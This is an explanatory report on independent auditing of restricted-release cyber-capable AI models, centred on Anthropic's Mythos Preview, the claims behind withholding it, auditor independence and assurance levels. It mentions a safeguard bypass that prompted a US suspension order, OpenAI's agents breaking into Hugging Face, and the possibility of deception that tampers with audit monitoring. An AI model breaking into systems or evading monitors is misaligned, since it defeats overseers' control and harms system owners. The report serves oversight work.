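# Third-party auditing of restricted-release dual-use AI models

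## What restricted release is and why outsiders want to check it

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but chose not to release it to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives this skill as the main reason for holding it back. Anthropic instead provided the model to organisations in a defensive programme. The launch text, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the initial total at roughly 50.

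In a restricted release, the developer gives a model only to selected users, or only with some abilities blocked, instead of releasing it in full to the public. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released this way, is also a dual-use model, meaning that its abilities serve both defence and attack. Anthropic said that its staff had used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. But the company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), said that over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet and that it would be irresponsible to describe them. The public therefore got a few worked examples and had to take the rest of Anthropic's claim of great danger on trust. Some observers saw other possible motives for the restriction. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes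 its latest model is too dangerous to release* found the company's case credible, but also pointed to a shortage of computing power and a wish to protect its lead over competitors.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

An invented example explains the terms. A public library lets its readers look up their loans on a website, where each reader's loans are listed on a page under their card number. The program checks that a visitor has logged in, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the card number on the page belongs to that visitor, so any reader can open any other reader's page.

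The forgotten check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. It may cause no harm for years. But somebody could write a short program that runs through all the card numbers and copies each page. That program would be an exploit, which is code or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve an effect, in this case stealing a whole town's reading history. The maintainer, the person or organisation responsible for the software, is expected to write a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. Here the patch would be one added line.

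As long as the maintainer doesn't know about the forgotten check, the flaw is a zero-day and has no patch. Once a patch is published, the flaw remains dangerous until every library running the software installs it, and an attacker can read the patch to learn where the flaw is. Carlini and colleagues call a flaw that is known but not yet widely patched an N-day. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to publish evidence, because describing a flaw can remain dangerous for some time after a patch is released.

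Attackers and defenders both need to find the forgotten check. The defender then adds the missing line of code, while the attacker writes the copying program. Defenders often write a small exploit first too, to convince the maintainer that the flaw is real. In Anthropic's own tests, Carlini and colleagues had the model deliver each finding with a demonstration exploit and the steps to reproduce it. They say that nobody trained the model specifically for this work, and that the ability came with general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which improved both patching and exploiting. If that is right, a developer cannot simply build a model that patches flaws but is unable to exploit them.

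A model's abilities to find and exploit vulnerabilities can improve at different rates. A month before the announcement of Mythos Preview, Anthropic described its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview improved most at exploitation. An outsider judging whether a model is dangerous therefore has to assess finding and exploiting separately.

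The history of fuzzers suggests a reason to restrict such a model temporarily rather than permanently. Security researchers once had similar worries about these tools, which feed a program masses of random input until it crashes. Attackers did use them, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to end up the same way, after a difficult period in which attackers may have the advantage. On this reasoning, Project Glasswing gives defenders time to repair the most important systems before models of similar ability become common. The value of the restriction then depends on how long this head start lasts, which depends partly on what other developers do.

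### Forms of restriction

In the strictest form of restricted release, nobody outside the developer gets the model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed releasing its newest model and limited even employees' use of it, because protections against misuse and unauthorised actions were not ready. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the delay could be extended if the company was not satisfied with progress by January.

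A developer can also release the model to partners it selects individually, as Anthropic did in April. The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity work, but they faced few restrictions within that field. Anthropic monitored for misuse with classifiers, which are programs that sort requests by type. It chose not to let them block any requests, so that trusted defenders could work without interruption. Protection against misuse therefore depended on the choice of partners and on monitoring.

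When a developer restricts release to vetted users, it offers the model to a class of customer and checks each applicant. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, this way in November 2026. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, the model went first to select customers of Daybreak Red, the company's access tier for authorised work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission), and all approved customers of the tier were due to get access within weeks. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, Shao (2026) attributes the small initial release to fear of misuse.

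The mildest form of restricted release is a public release with some abilities blocked. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) described OpenAI's plan to do this with its general-purpose model Astra. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into three classes, which show what a developer might block. The first class, which includes writing computer worms, is almost never innocent. The second, which includes developing exploits, has honest uses but could do great harm. The third, which includes looking for vulnerabilities, is mostly harmless. For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block worm writing and, in many or most cases, exploit development.

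A model or a group of users can move from one form of restricted release to another. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the Glasswing partners would join one tier of a wider programme that security professionals can apply to, which turns named partners into vetted users. More than two companies restrict releases. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported in September that Google was keeping its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.

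How a model is restricted largely determines what outsiders can learn about it without the developer's help. Anyone can try to get past the blocks on a public model, but a refusal reveals little about what the model could do without those blocks. Under partner access, only the chosen partners can try the model, and they work under the developer's terms. If a model stays inside the company, outsiders can use it only by invitation. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that they expected non-public information to become more important, partly because developers might keep dangerous systems for internal use or for certain customers, and tests of public products would then miss them.

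### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI called a language model too dangerous to publish before Anthropic did. Its *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, presented GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text. OpenAI withheld the trained model because it feared malicious uses, and published a much smaller version instead. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no side on whether this was correct, but it criticised how OpenAI went about it and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. Almost the same complaint came up again in 2026.

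OpenAI then released the model in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, explains that the intervals left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. A language model's size is usually given in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The February version had 124 million, the May version 355 million and the August version 774 million. Meanwhile, four research organisations could study the unreleased full model. In August OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced that he had replicated the model and would publish it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

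In November 2019 OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters. It said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and it conceded that determined people could replicate a language model without any release. Understanding AI considers the original fear overblown. That may be right, but nine months without strong evidence of misuse cannot show what an immediate release would have done. In August OpenAI had written that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plans, but it did not say how much of either it would take, which left it considerable discretion.

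GPT-2 was the easier case in one respect, because much of the evidence about its dangers could be published without helping anyone do harm. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text, and OpenAI published the scores. The largest model scored only slightly higher than the second-largest.

### Who does the checking

The checks on Mythos Preview made public in spring 2026 were of different kinds. The system card is a self-report by Anthropic, the model's developer. A self-report can be honest and very detailed, and the developer knows the model best, but it also has the most at stake and chose what to measure and publish. The card includes results from outside testers, but it gives Anthropic's summary of their cyber results and does not name the organisations that ran those tests, so a reader who relies on them is still relying on Anthropic.

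Anthropic also hired professional security contractors to review bug reports before it sent them to maintainers. Carlini and colleagues report that the contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reviewed cases, which is useful evidence that the reports were not made up. But Anthropic set the question for its own purposes and published the result in its own post. It asked the contractors to judge individual flaws, not whether the model should stay restricted.

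*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports tests that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, designed, ran and published itself. In one test, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Within these limits, the tests give the public much stronger evidence of what the model can do than a self-report would. They do not address whether available safeguards would have made a general release safe, or whether some fifty partners were the right ones.

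In this report, a third-party audit is a check of a developer's claims by an independent body that uses non-public information and states a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues divide the work into verification (confirming whether a specific claim is true) and evaluation (measuring or analysing the properties of systems and the organisations that run them). In their scheme, an audit includes both and assesses the developer against relevant standards as well as its own claims. A firm hired by the developer can conduct an audit if it is free to choose its methods and publish an unwelcome result. Brundage and colleagues foresee private auditing firms, including for-profit ones, and ask for disclosure of financial ties and urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

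In the November announcement, Amodei also said that Anthropic had embedded METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and other outside evaluators in the company with "employee-like access". This access solves much of the problem of non-public information, but it amounts to an audit of a restricted release only when the evaluators say, on their own authority, whether the stated reasons for the restriction hold.

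In the Mythos case, auditors also lack a rule to judge the company's decision against. Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its decision not to make the model generally available did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the published rules for managing the gravest risks of its models. An auditor therefore has to verify the factual claims Anthropic made in support of the decision, rather than check whether the company followed its policy.

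### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

The most convincing evidence that a model can find serious zero-days is an example of one it has found. In the library example, a sceptic would want to see the forgotten check, but anyone who has seen it can copy the loan records. Stronger evidence is therefore more harmful to publish. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that some of their claims are "difficult to verify" because they describe many flaws only in general terms. They published fingerprints of the withheld documents so that the originals can be matched against them later, but the fingerprints give a sceptic nothing to examine in the meantime.

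Waiting for the flaws to become public helps only in part. Anthropic committed to revealing the document behind each fingerprint within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the maintainer, but a government or a bank wants to know now whether to believe the warning. The first flaws to become public are also a poor sample, because they are the ones that maintainers repaired quickly and the company chose to write about. Evidence about a model's safeguards is also risky to publish, since a full account of how testers got past them would show others how to do it again. Brundage and colleagues expect developers to publish less about their systems for that reason.

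Secrecy on these grounds is legitimate, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the claims are inflated. Financial auditors address the same problem by examining a company's confidential books and publishing an opinion without disclosing the books. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI, so that the public could rely on the judgement of somebody who has seen the evidence and has no stake in the result.

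An audit of a restricted release starts with the developer's reasons for the restriction, which the auditor breaks into claims that could each be shown false. The parties agree on who will do the audit and what the auditor may see, and the auditor tests what the withheld model can do. The record of private reports to software maintainers provides evidence that the developer does not fully control. Fingerprints published in advance let the auditor confirm what the developer had found and when, and the auditor checks a sample of the findings to judge whether the published totals are credible. If even the auditor should not see an exploit, there are ways to prove that it works without revealing it. The auditor then checks who can actually access the model and whether the audit itself could leak sensitive information. Only then can the auditor state a conclusion, its scope, and the conditions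 under which the restriction should end.

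## Turning the decision to withhold into claims that can be tested

A test can measure how often a model turns a flaw into a working exploit, but someone still has to decide whether that rate makes the model too dangerous to release. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic makes a narrower claim than the headline phrase "too dangerous to release", saying that broad availability could speed up attacks. That claim doesn't specify how much faster the attacks would come or what the company compared the model with.

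The decision becomes testable once an auditor writes out the argument behind it. For a release to selected partners, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. **Capability claim:** the model can do the dangerous thing, here finding and exploiting serious flaws with little human help.
2. **Comparison claim:** it can do substantially more of this than models anyone can already use.
3. **Safeguards claim:** available safeguards would not prevent serious misuse after a general release.
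4. **Containment claim:** only approved users can reach the model.
5. **Benefit claim:** limited access helps defenders more than it costs those left out.
6. **Conclusion:** the developer should give the model only to selected users.

Anthropic never listed its reasons this way, so an auditor has to collect them from several documents. The table shows what to look for.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it | Who holds the evidence |
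|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Repeated success on realistic targets, with budget and human help on record; flaws that maintainers confirm | Repeated failure on such targets despite good tools and an ample budget | The developer, outside testers with access, maintainers |
| Comparison | Far more successes than the best public models achieve on the same tasks with the same tools and budget | A public model that comes close at a cost and skill level attackers can manage | The developer for the withheld model; anyone for the public ones |
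| Safeguards | Skilled testers keep getting dangerous help past the best available blocks | Blocks that withstand such testers and still let most honest work through | The developer and the testers it admits |
| Containment | Complete access records that match the list of approved users | One confirmed outside user, or a stolen copy | The developer, the cloud companies that host the model, the partners |
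| Benefit | Patches that partners would not have had in time without the model | Partners could have found the same flaws with public models, or excluded organisations suffer greater losses | Partners, maintainers and excluded organisations, each with a part |

### The claims in the case of Mythos Preview

A capability claim has to state the target and the conditions. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview produced working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. According to Anthropic's system card, the model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had already discovered and Mozilla had since fixed, and it made five attempts from each. The test version lacked the browser's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Almost every successful attempt used the same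 two flaws. The result is good evidence that the model can exploit known flaws in one component of a browser. It does not show 181 different ways into Firefox, or that the model can take over an up-to-date browser. For that, Carlini and colleagues offer only one example, in which the model combined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandbox. That example is much stronger evidence of danger than the 181 exploits.

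The system card also reports that, in outside tests, the model could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control environment and found no new exploits in a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. These results show where the claimed capability ends, but only provisionally, because the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

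The Firefox figures provide little evidence for the comparison claim, because they compare Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, while the claim covers every public model, including those of other companies. The gap also depends on the task. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67, a far smaller difference than in the exploit test. In May Anthropic wrote that many generally available models could find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones, and could not exploit them as effectively. An auditor should therefore state the comparison claim separately for finding and for exploiting vulnerabilities. The claim should also be dated, because in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

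The safeguards claim needs one even more. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such models, and gave this as its reason for not releasing them. On 2 June it said it had yet to develop them. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a week later the company put Fable 5, a new model of the same class, on general release. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* quotes the company as saying its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

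The two June statements can both be true. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to another model, Opus 4.8, so the public gets the new model without its cyber abilities. Anthropic's system card for the new model says that trusted partners get a second configuration, Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. On 2 June, the company said it lacked a safeguard strong enough to stop attacks and precise enough to let defensive work through. A developer can always block a whole subject, so the safeguards claim means little until the developer states how much legitimate work the blocks may stop. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5's safeguards activate in under 5% of sessions on average, but the figure is presumably much higher for security professionals.

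Several companies hold the evidence on containment, because partners could reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's service and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An auditor who sees only Anthropic's records may miss an unauthorised user who gained access through one of those platforms.

The benefit claim is the hardest to test, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Counting discovered flaws is not enough, because an unpatched flaw still leaves users exposed. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, and it knew of patches for 75 of them. The company gave several reasons for the low number, including that the usual 90-day repair period had barely begun. As for the drawbacks of withholding, Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers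 would probably need access to the most advanced tools. At that point, about 200 organisations had access or were about to get it.

### How the claims combine

Suppose a withheld model can find the library's forgotten check and write the program that copies the loan records in nine attempts out of ten. The capability claim is true. But if a free model succeeds just as often, a thief doesn't need the withheld one, and withholding it doesn't protect the library's readers. The case for withholding depends on the harm a release would add, so it fails when the comparison claim is false, however capable the model is.

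For this reason an auditor has to compare the models at equal cost and user skill. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. If a public model can do the same only with a month of expert guidance, releasing the withheld model would still add a great deal of harm, because far more people could use it. The public models should also be tested with their own safeguards in place, since attackers have to get past those too.

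Anthropic used the comparison argument in its own defence in June. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, and to comply it had to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details, but the company understood the concern to be a method of bypassing safeguards. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public, a US government order* quotes the company's reply that the capability was "already available in other publicly-available models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that was correct, the bypass showed a weakness in the safeguards but added little danger. The same test applies to the company's reasons for withholding Mythos Preview in April. That month, the security firm Aisle said it had reproduced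 many of the published examples with smaller public models.

If the safeguards claim is false, the developer can release the model with blocks instead of withholding it. If the containment claim is false, the restriction keeps out honest outsiders while some dishonest ones get in, which is more a reason to tighten access than to open it. If the benefit claim is false, that mainly counts against the choice of partners, and the remedy might be more partners, different ones or none. Finding the benefit claim unproven therefore does not show that the model should be public.

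### Facts, judgements and the company's policy

Each claim depends on a threshold that words such as "serious", "substantially" and "prevent" leave unstated. An auditor can count the exploits a model completes, but someone has to choose how many count as "substantially more" than the best public model completes. One reasonable person might choose twice as many and another five times. Such thresholds are choices, so the auditor should not present them as findings. The benefit claim also requires weighing the protection of one group against the exposure of another, and no measurement settles how to do that. An auditor can ask the developer to write down its thresholds before the tests begin, record who chose them, and report whether a stricter or looser threshold would change the result.

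A developer's safety policy is the natural place to look for such thresholds. The version in force when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, which had taken effect five days earlier. Its table lists four thresholds:

- help with known types of chemical or biological weapons
- help with new and far more destructive ones
- opportunities for an AI system to commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences
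- automated research in key fields, above all in AI itself

None of them covers misuse of a model for cyberattacks. The policy says it concentrates on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most and is not meant to be comprehensive.

In the system card, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in the areas its policy covers. For new chemical and biological weapons, it expected this to hold even after a general release. The policy's text therefore supports Anthropic's footnote saying that the policy did not require the restriction. Readers have drawn opposite lessons from that footnote. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, one interpretation was that the policy had failed to control the release of a dangerous model. A commenter replied that the company might have seen a specific threat that the policy was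 not written to cover. Both may be right, because the policy did not restrict the model and the company went further than the policy required.

When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, the policy requires it to publish an explanation of how the new model changes the assessment. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed the deadline for publishing this explanation. Anthropic wrote in its launch text that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. An auditor could use dated access records to settle whether Anthropic complied, but this would not show whether the model was dangerous.

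### The argument of Schneier and Lie

Ten days after the announcement, the security writer Bruce Schneier republished on his blog an essay that he and David Lie had written for The Globe and Mail. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) does not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, and calls the decision to hold the model back evidence of seriousness. Its complaint is that the public can't judge the decision. The steps are these:

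1. The public has seen only selected successes.
2. It does not know how often the model reports a flaw in sound code.
3. Without that rate, nobody outside can tell whether the successes are typical.
4. Such models do best on widely used software like the code they learned from, and the first partners are mostly the makers of that software. Industrial controls, medical devices and regional banking systems are neglected.
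5. One private company is deciding whose systems get defended first, and people who depend on the others have no say.
6. Therefore the developer's internal judgement should not be the only control. The world needs independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

Anthropic largely concedes that the public saw only selected successes. Carlini and colleagues respond that even the few flaws they could describe clearly show a leap in ability. Selected cases can prove that a model can do something, but they cannot show what Schneier and Lie want to know, which is how often it succeeds and how much skilled labour each success takes.

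Carlini and colleagues respond to the concern about false alarms by noting that they looked mainly for memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside its assigned memory. Automatic tools can tell whether a reported error of this kind is real. Such a tool would not catch the library's forgotten check, because the program shows the wrong reader's loans without crashing.

In May Anthropic gave a fuller reply. Independent security firms, and in a few cases the company itself, had reviewed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were both real and high or critical in severity. The second figure is less encouraging than April's 89% agreement on severity, although the two measures differ. The reply answers only part of the objection, because Schneier and Lie asked about the model's unfiltered output. In the April procedure,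 a second run of the model discarded weak reports before any human saw them. If the later scan worked the same way, the May figures cover only the findings that remained after filtering.

False alarms also matter less to some of the claims than the essay suggests. An attacker can test exploits and discard those that fail, so a high false-alarm rate makes attacks slower and more expensive but not impossible. Maintainers have to read every report, so false alarms directly waste their time. The missing false-alarm rate therefore matters most for the benefit claim.

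Schneier and Lie give no measurements to support their point about neglected software, but the model's failure in the simulated industrial environment is consistent with it. They add that an attacker who knows such systems well could supply the expertise the model lacks. An auditor could test this by pairing the model with a control-systems engineer and repeating the exercise.

In June Anthropic responded to the complaint about who is defended first by adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. This partly answers the objection, but selecting partners by scale still leaves a regional bank's supplier waiting for access. Wider access also increases the risk of abuse. A reader of Schneier's blog asked how much worse that risk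 would become once professors shared the model with their graduate students, and the essay does not assess this.

An audit that confirmed all five claims would not answer the objection to a private company making the choice, because that objection is about who has the right to decide. Anthropic conceded a little to this objection in its launch text by suggesting that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually be the best place for this work.

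### Motives

Warnings about a dangerous model bring attention to the company that built it. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who call Anthropic's warnings scaremongering for marketing, and notes that a version of the supposedly too dangerous model was on sale two months later. A shortage of computing power would also give a company reason to limit its customers. The partners in Project Glasswing were also future buyers. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

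The restriction also cost the company money, because it gave up months of sales to everyone else and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Some observers outside the programme accepted the company's reasons. The software developer Simon Willison, for example, found the risks credible and thought the extra time for defenders was a reasonable trade-off.

A developer's motives don't settle whether its claims are true, because a company that wants publicity may still have built a dangerous model, and one that sincerely fears its model may have misjudged it. Motives do affect how much outsiders should trust the company's claims without other evidence. If a developer would call its model dangerous whether or not it was, the announcement is no evidence of danger. The announcement is stronger evidence if making it loses the developer a great deal of revenue. Outsiders can seldom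 tell which effect is larger, so they should check most thoroughly where the developer both gains from a particular answer and controls the evidence for it.

The claims a company benefits from exaggerating can change. In April, a company seeking publicity would have been tempted to exaggerate the model's abilities, but by June it had a product to sell and more reason to exaggerate the safeguards. An auditor who was sceptical of the warning about the model's abilities should be at least as sceptical of the later assurance about its safeguards.

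### Two ways to be wrong

A developer can withhold a harmless model or release a harmful one. The following numbers are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. Suppose that withholding a harmless model for six months costs society $100 million, because defenders miss flaws and useful work goes undone. Releasing a harmful model causes $1,900 million in additional damage. Correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that the model is harmful, then:

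- expected cost of releasing = *p* × $1,900 million
- expected cost of withholding = (1 − *p*) × $100 million

The expected costs of releasing and withholding are equal when *p* is 5%. At 20%, releasing has an expected cost of $380 million and withholding $80 million, so the developer should withhold the model even though it is probably harmless. At 2%, the expected costs are $38 million for releasing and $98 million for withholding, so the developer should release it.

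Now suppose an audit finds that attackers could already do 95% of the damage with public models. A release would then add only $95 million of damage. At the same 20% probability, the expected cost of releasing falls to $19 million, well below the $80 million cost of withholding. The weaker comparison claim reverses the decision, even though the model is as capable as before.

When the possible damage is much larger than the loss from delay, a developer can be right to withhold a model on evidence that would not convince a sceptic. An auditor can therefore find the capability claim unproven without finding that the decision was wrong. But this reasoning can justify almost any restriction if the developer can assume a large enough disaster. The auditor should ask for the developer's estimates, calculate the break-even probability, and report whether other plausible estimates would reverse the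 conclusion.

The example leaves out how easily each mistake can be undone. A developer can release a withheld model later, but OpenAI could not recall GPT-2's parameters once it had published them. Fable 5 was an intermediate case. Anthropic could switch it off because it ran on computers that the company and its cloud partners controlled, but that could not take back anything users had learned from it in the three days before.

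## Choosing an auditor and securing access

The developer holds most of the evidence about a withheld model, so an auditor needs its cooperation to begin testing. The developer can influence the audit without lying, by choosing the auditor and what the auditor examines. Anyone judging an audit should therefore read the terms under which it was conducted before reading its findings.

### What makes an auditor independent

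Suppose the firm that sells the library software hires an inspector. The firm can influence the result in four ways: it pays her, it asks her only whether the login page works, it can delete anything it dislikes from her report, and it has hinted at a consulting contract next year. She truthfully reports that the login page works, but nobody learns that any reader can open any other reader's loan records.

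Brundage and colleagues want an auditor's fee never to depend on the result, but they add that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favorable report. Other industries usually treat it as a warning sign when a single client supplies 10% or 15% of an auditing firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI auditors may need a higher limit, since there are so few leading AI companies to audit. They would prefer that someone other than the audited company pay, and in January they called for progress on this by the end of 2026. In October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian was still asking who would pay. Unpaid evaluators also face pressure, because they need the company to grant them access again.

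Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to choose the measures and the standard of success, and to widen the inquiry if something unexpected turns up. They also recommend that auditors write down their questions and criteria before they see any results. This makes it harder for the auditor, as well as the company, to change them to suit the results.

A company has fair reasons to see a draft of the audit report before publication. It may spot factual errors, and an audit of a cyber model will contain details that could help attackers. The company can ask the auditor to remove such details, but it should have no power to change or suppress the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the company's objections on record so that readers can see how the auditor answered them.

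Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, separate auditing from consulting, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditor and company. Few people have the right expertise, and many of them own shares in AI companies, so Brundage and colleagues would let these shareholders help in lesser roles if they disclose their holdings.

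### The candidates

The British government funds the AI Security Institute, so no developer can threaten its budget. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, it is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. The institute designs its own tests and published its own results on Mythos Preview. Its weakness is that its access to models depends on voluntary agreements with companies in another country. Britain also wants a foothold in the AI industry, which could make it awkward for the institute to judge an American company harshly.

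The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also has no commercial ties. Brundage and colleagues credit both government bodies with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But the US government has taken a position on who may use these models, most visibly when it ordered restrictions in June. A body inside the executive branch may find it hard to publish a conclusion that contradicts the White House, so readers would want to know in advance who can approve its reports.

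Among the non-profits, METR has a published record of working with non-public material. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR used a version of Anthropic's report with five passages missing from the public text, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions. It also published its original review beside the updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Other auditors would do well to do the same.

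METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR also had access to models that were not on general release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, so developers can evidently arrange such access when they want to. The pilot examined misalignment, the risk that AI systems act against their developers' intentions, so it does not show whether a developer was right to withhold a model over its hacking ability.

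Small non-profits can run short of time and people. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in the end. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than that of human researchers. The field is also small. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which makes the case for third-party audits, has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that evaluate AI models and might supply such audits. These co-authors therefore have an interest in the paper's case, though it may still be right.

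Contracted security firms are good at judging whether an exploit works. The firms that reviewed Anthropic's bug reports are weak candidates to lead an audit, however, because Anthropic hired them and set the question they answered. They could do the same work for a lead auditor who sets the question and takes responsibility for the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend this arrangement when no single organisation has all the necessary skills.

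Partner companies have used the model on their own systems, so they know things about its value to defenders that no institute can learn in a laboratory. But their access is a privilege, and they keep their head start only while the model's release is restricted. Some also sell the developer's models through their cloud platforms. An auditor should therefore interview them about the benefit claim but not ask them to judge it.

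Accenture, a consulting company, is both an evaluator and a business partner of Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that Anthropic had named it as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its criteria and rules out holding equity in the company. Accenture is probably large enough to survive losing one client, but it still gains when Anthropic's business grows, so it is poorly placed to judge whether Anthropic should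 sell a model.

A government institute or a non-profit is the best lead auditor for a restricted release, with security firms as subcontractors and partners as sources of evidence. The choice between the two depends on which can get access to the model and publish its findings.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification and evaluation of a developer, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues want such audits to consider the whole company, because an auditor who assesses one system correctly can still misjudge the risk. They call this an abstraction error. Restricted releases make it more likely, since a company may offer the public one configuration and its partners another. For example, an auditor who tested only Fable 5 would learn little about Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

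The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much the reader can rely on the conclusion.

An AAL-1 audit, which provides limited assurance, takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor has black-box access, meaning they can send requests to the model and read its output but can't examine its inner workings. They can also test several versions, see the model's written reasoning and switch off the classifiers that block requests. The company supplies some internal documents about the system and lets the auditor interview key staff. The audit can reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but it can miss those that take more skill to elicit, and the auditor largely takes the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 and considered this level achievable as of January.

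An AAL-2 audit, for moderate assurance, takes months at least. The auditor gets gray-box access, a partial view inside the system, and can remove and examine every safeguard. The auditor also receives records of computing use, past incidents and decisions, along with samples of training and testing logs, reads the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and interviews staff in several departments. With this material the auditor can repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model being audited is the one in use. The audit can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results but could miss a sophisticated fraud. Its estimated cost is $1 million or more. According to a January forecast, this level would become feasible by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in it.

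At AAL-3, high assurance, the lead auditor stays for years and may examine any system, process or decision. The auditor has full white-box access to the models' internals, and automatic monitoring flags changes. Several accredited auditors take part, and someone other than the company pays them. This should uncover most concealment, though an auditor could still miss extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself. Brundage and colleagues thought this level might be ready in early 2027.

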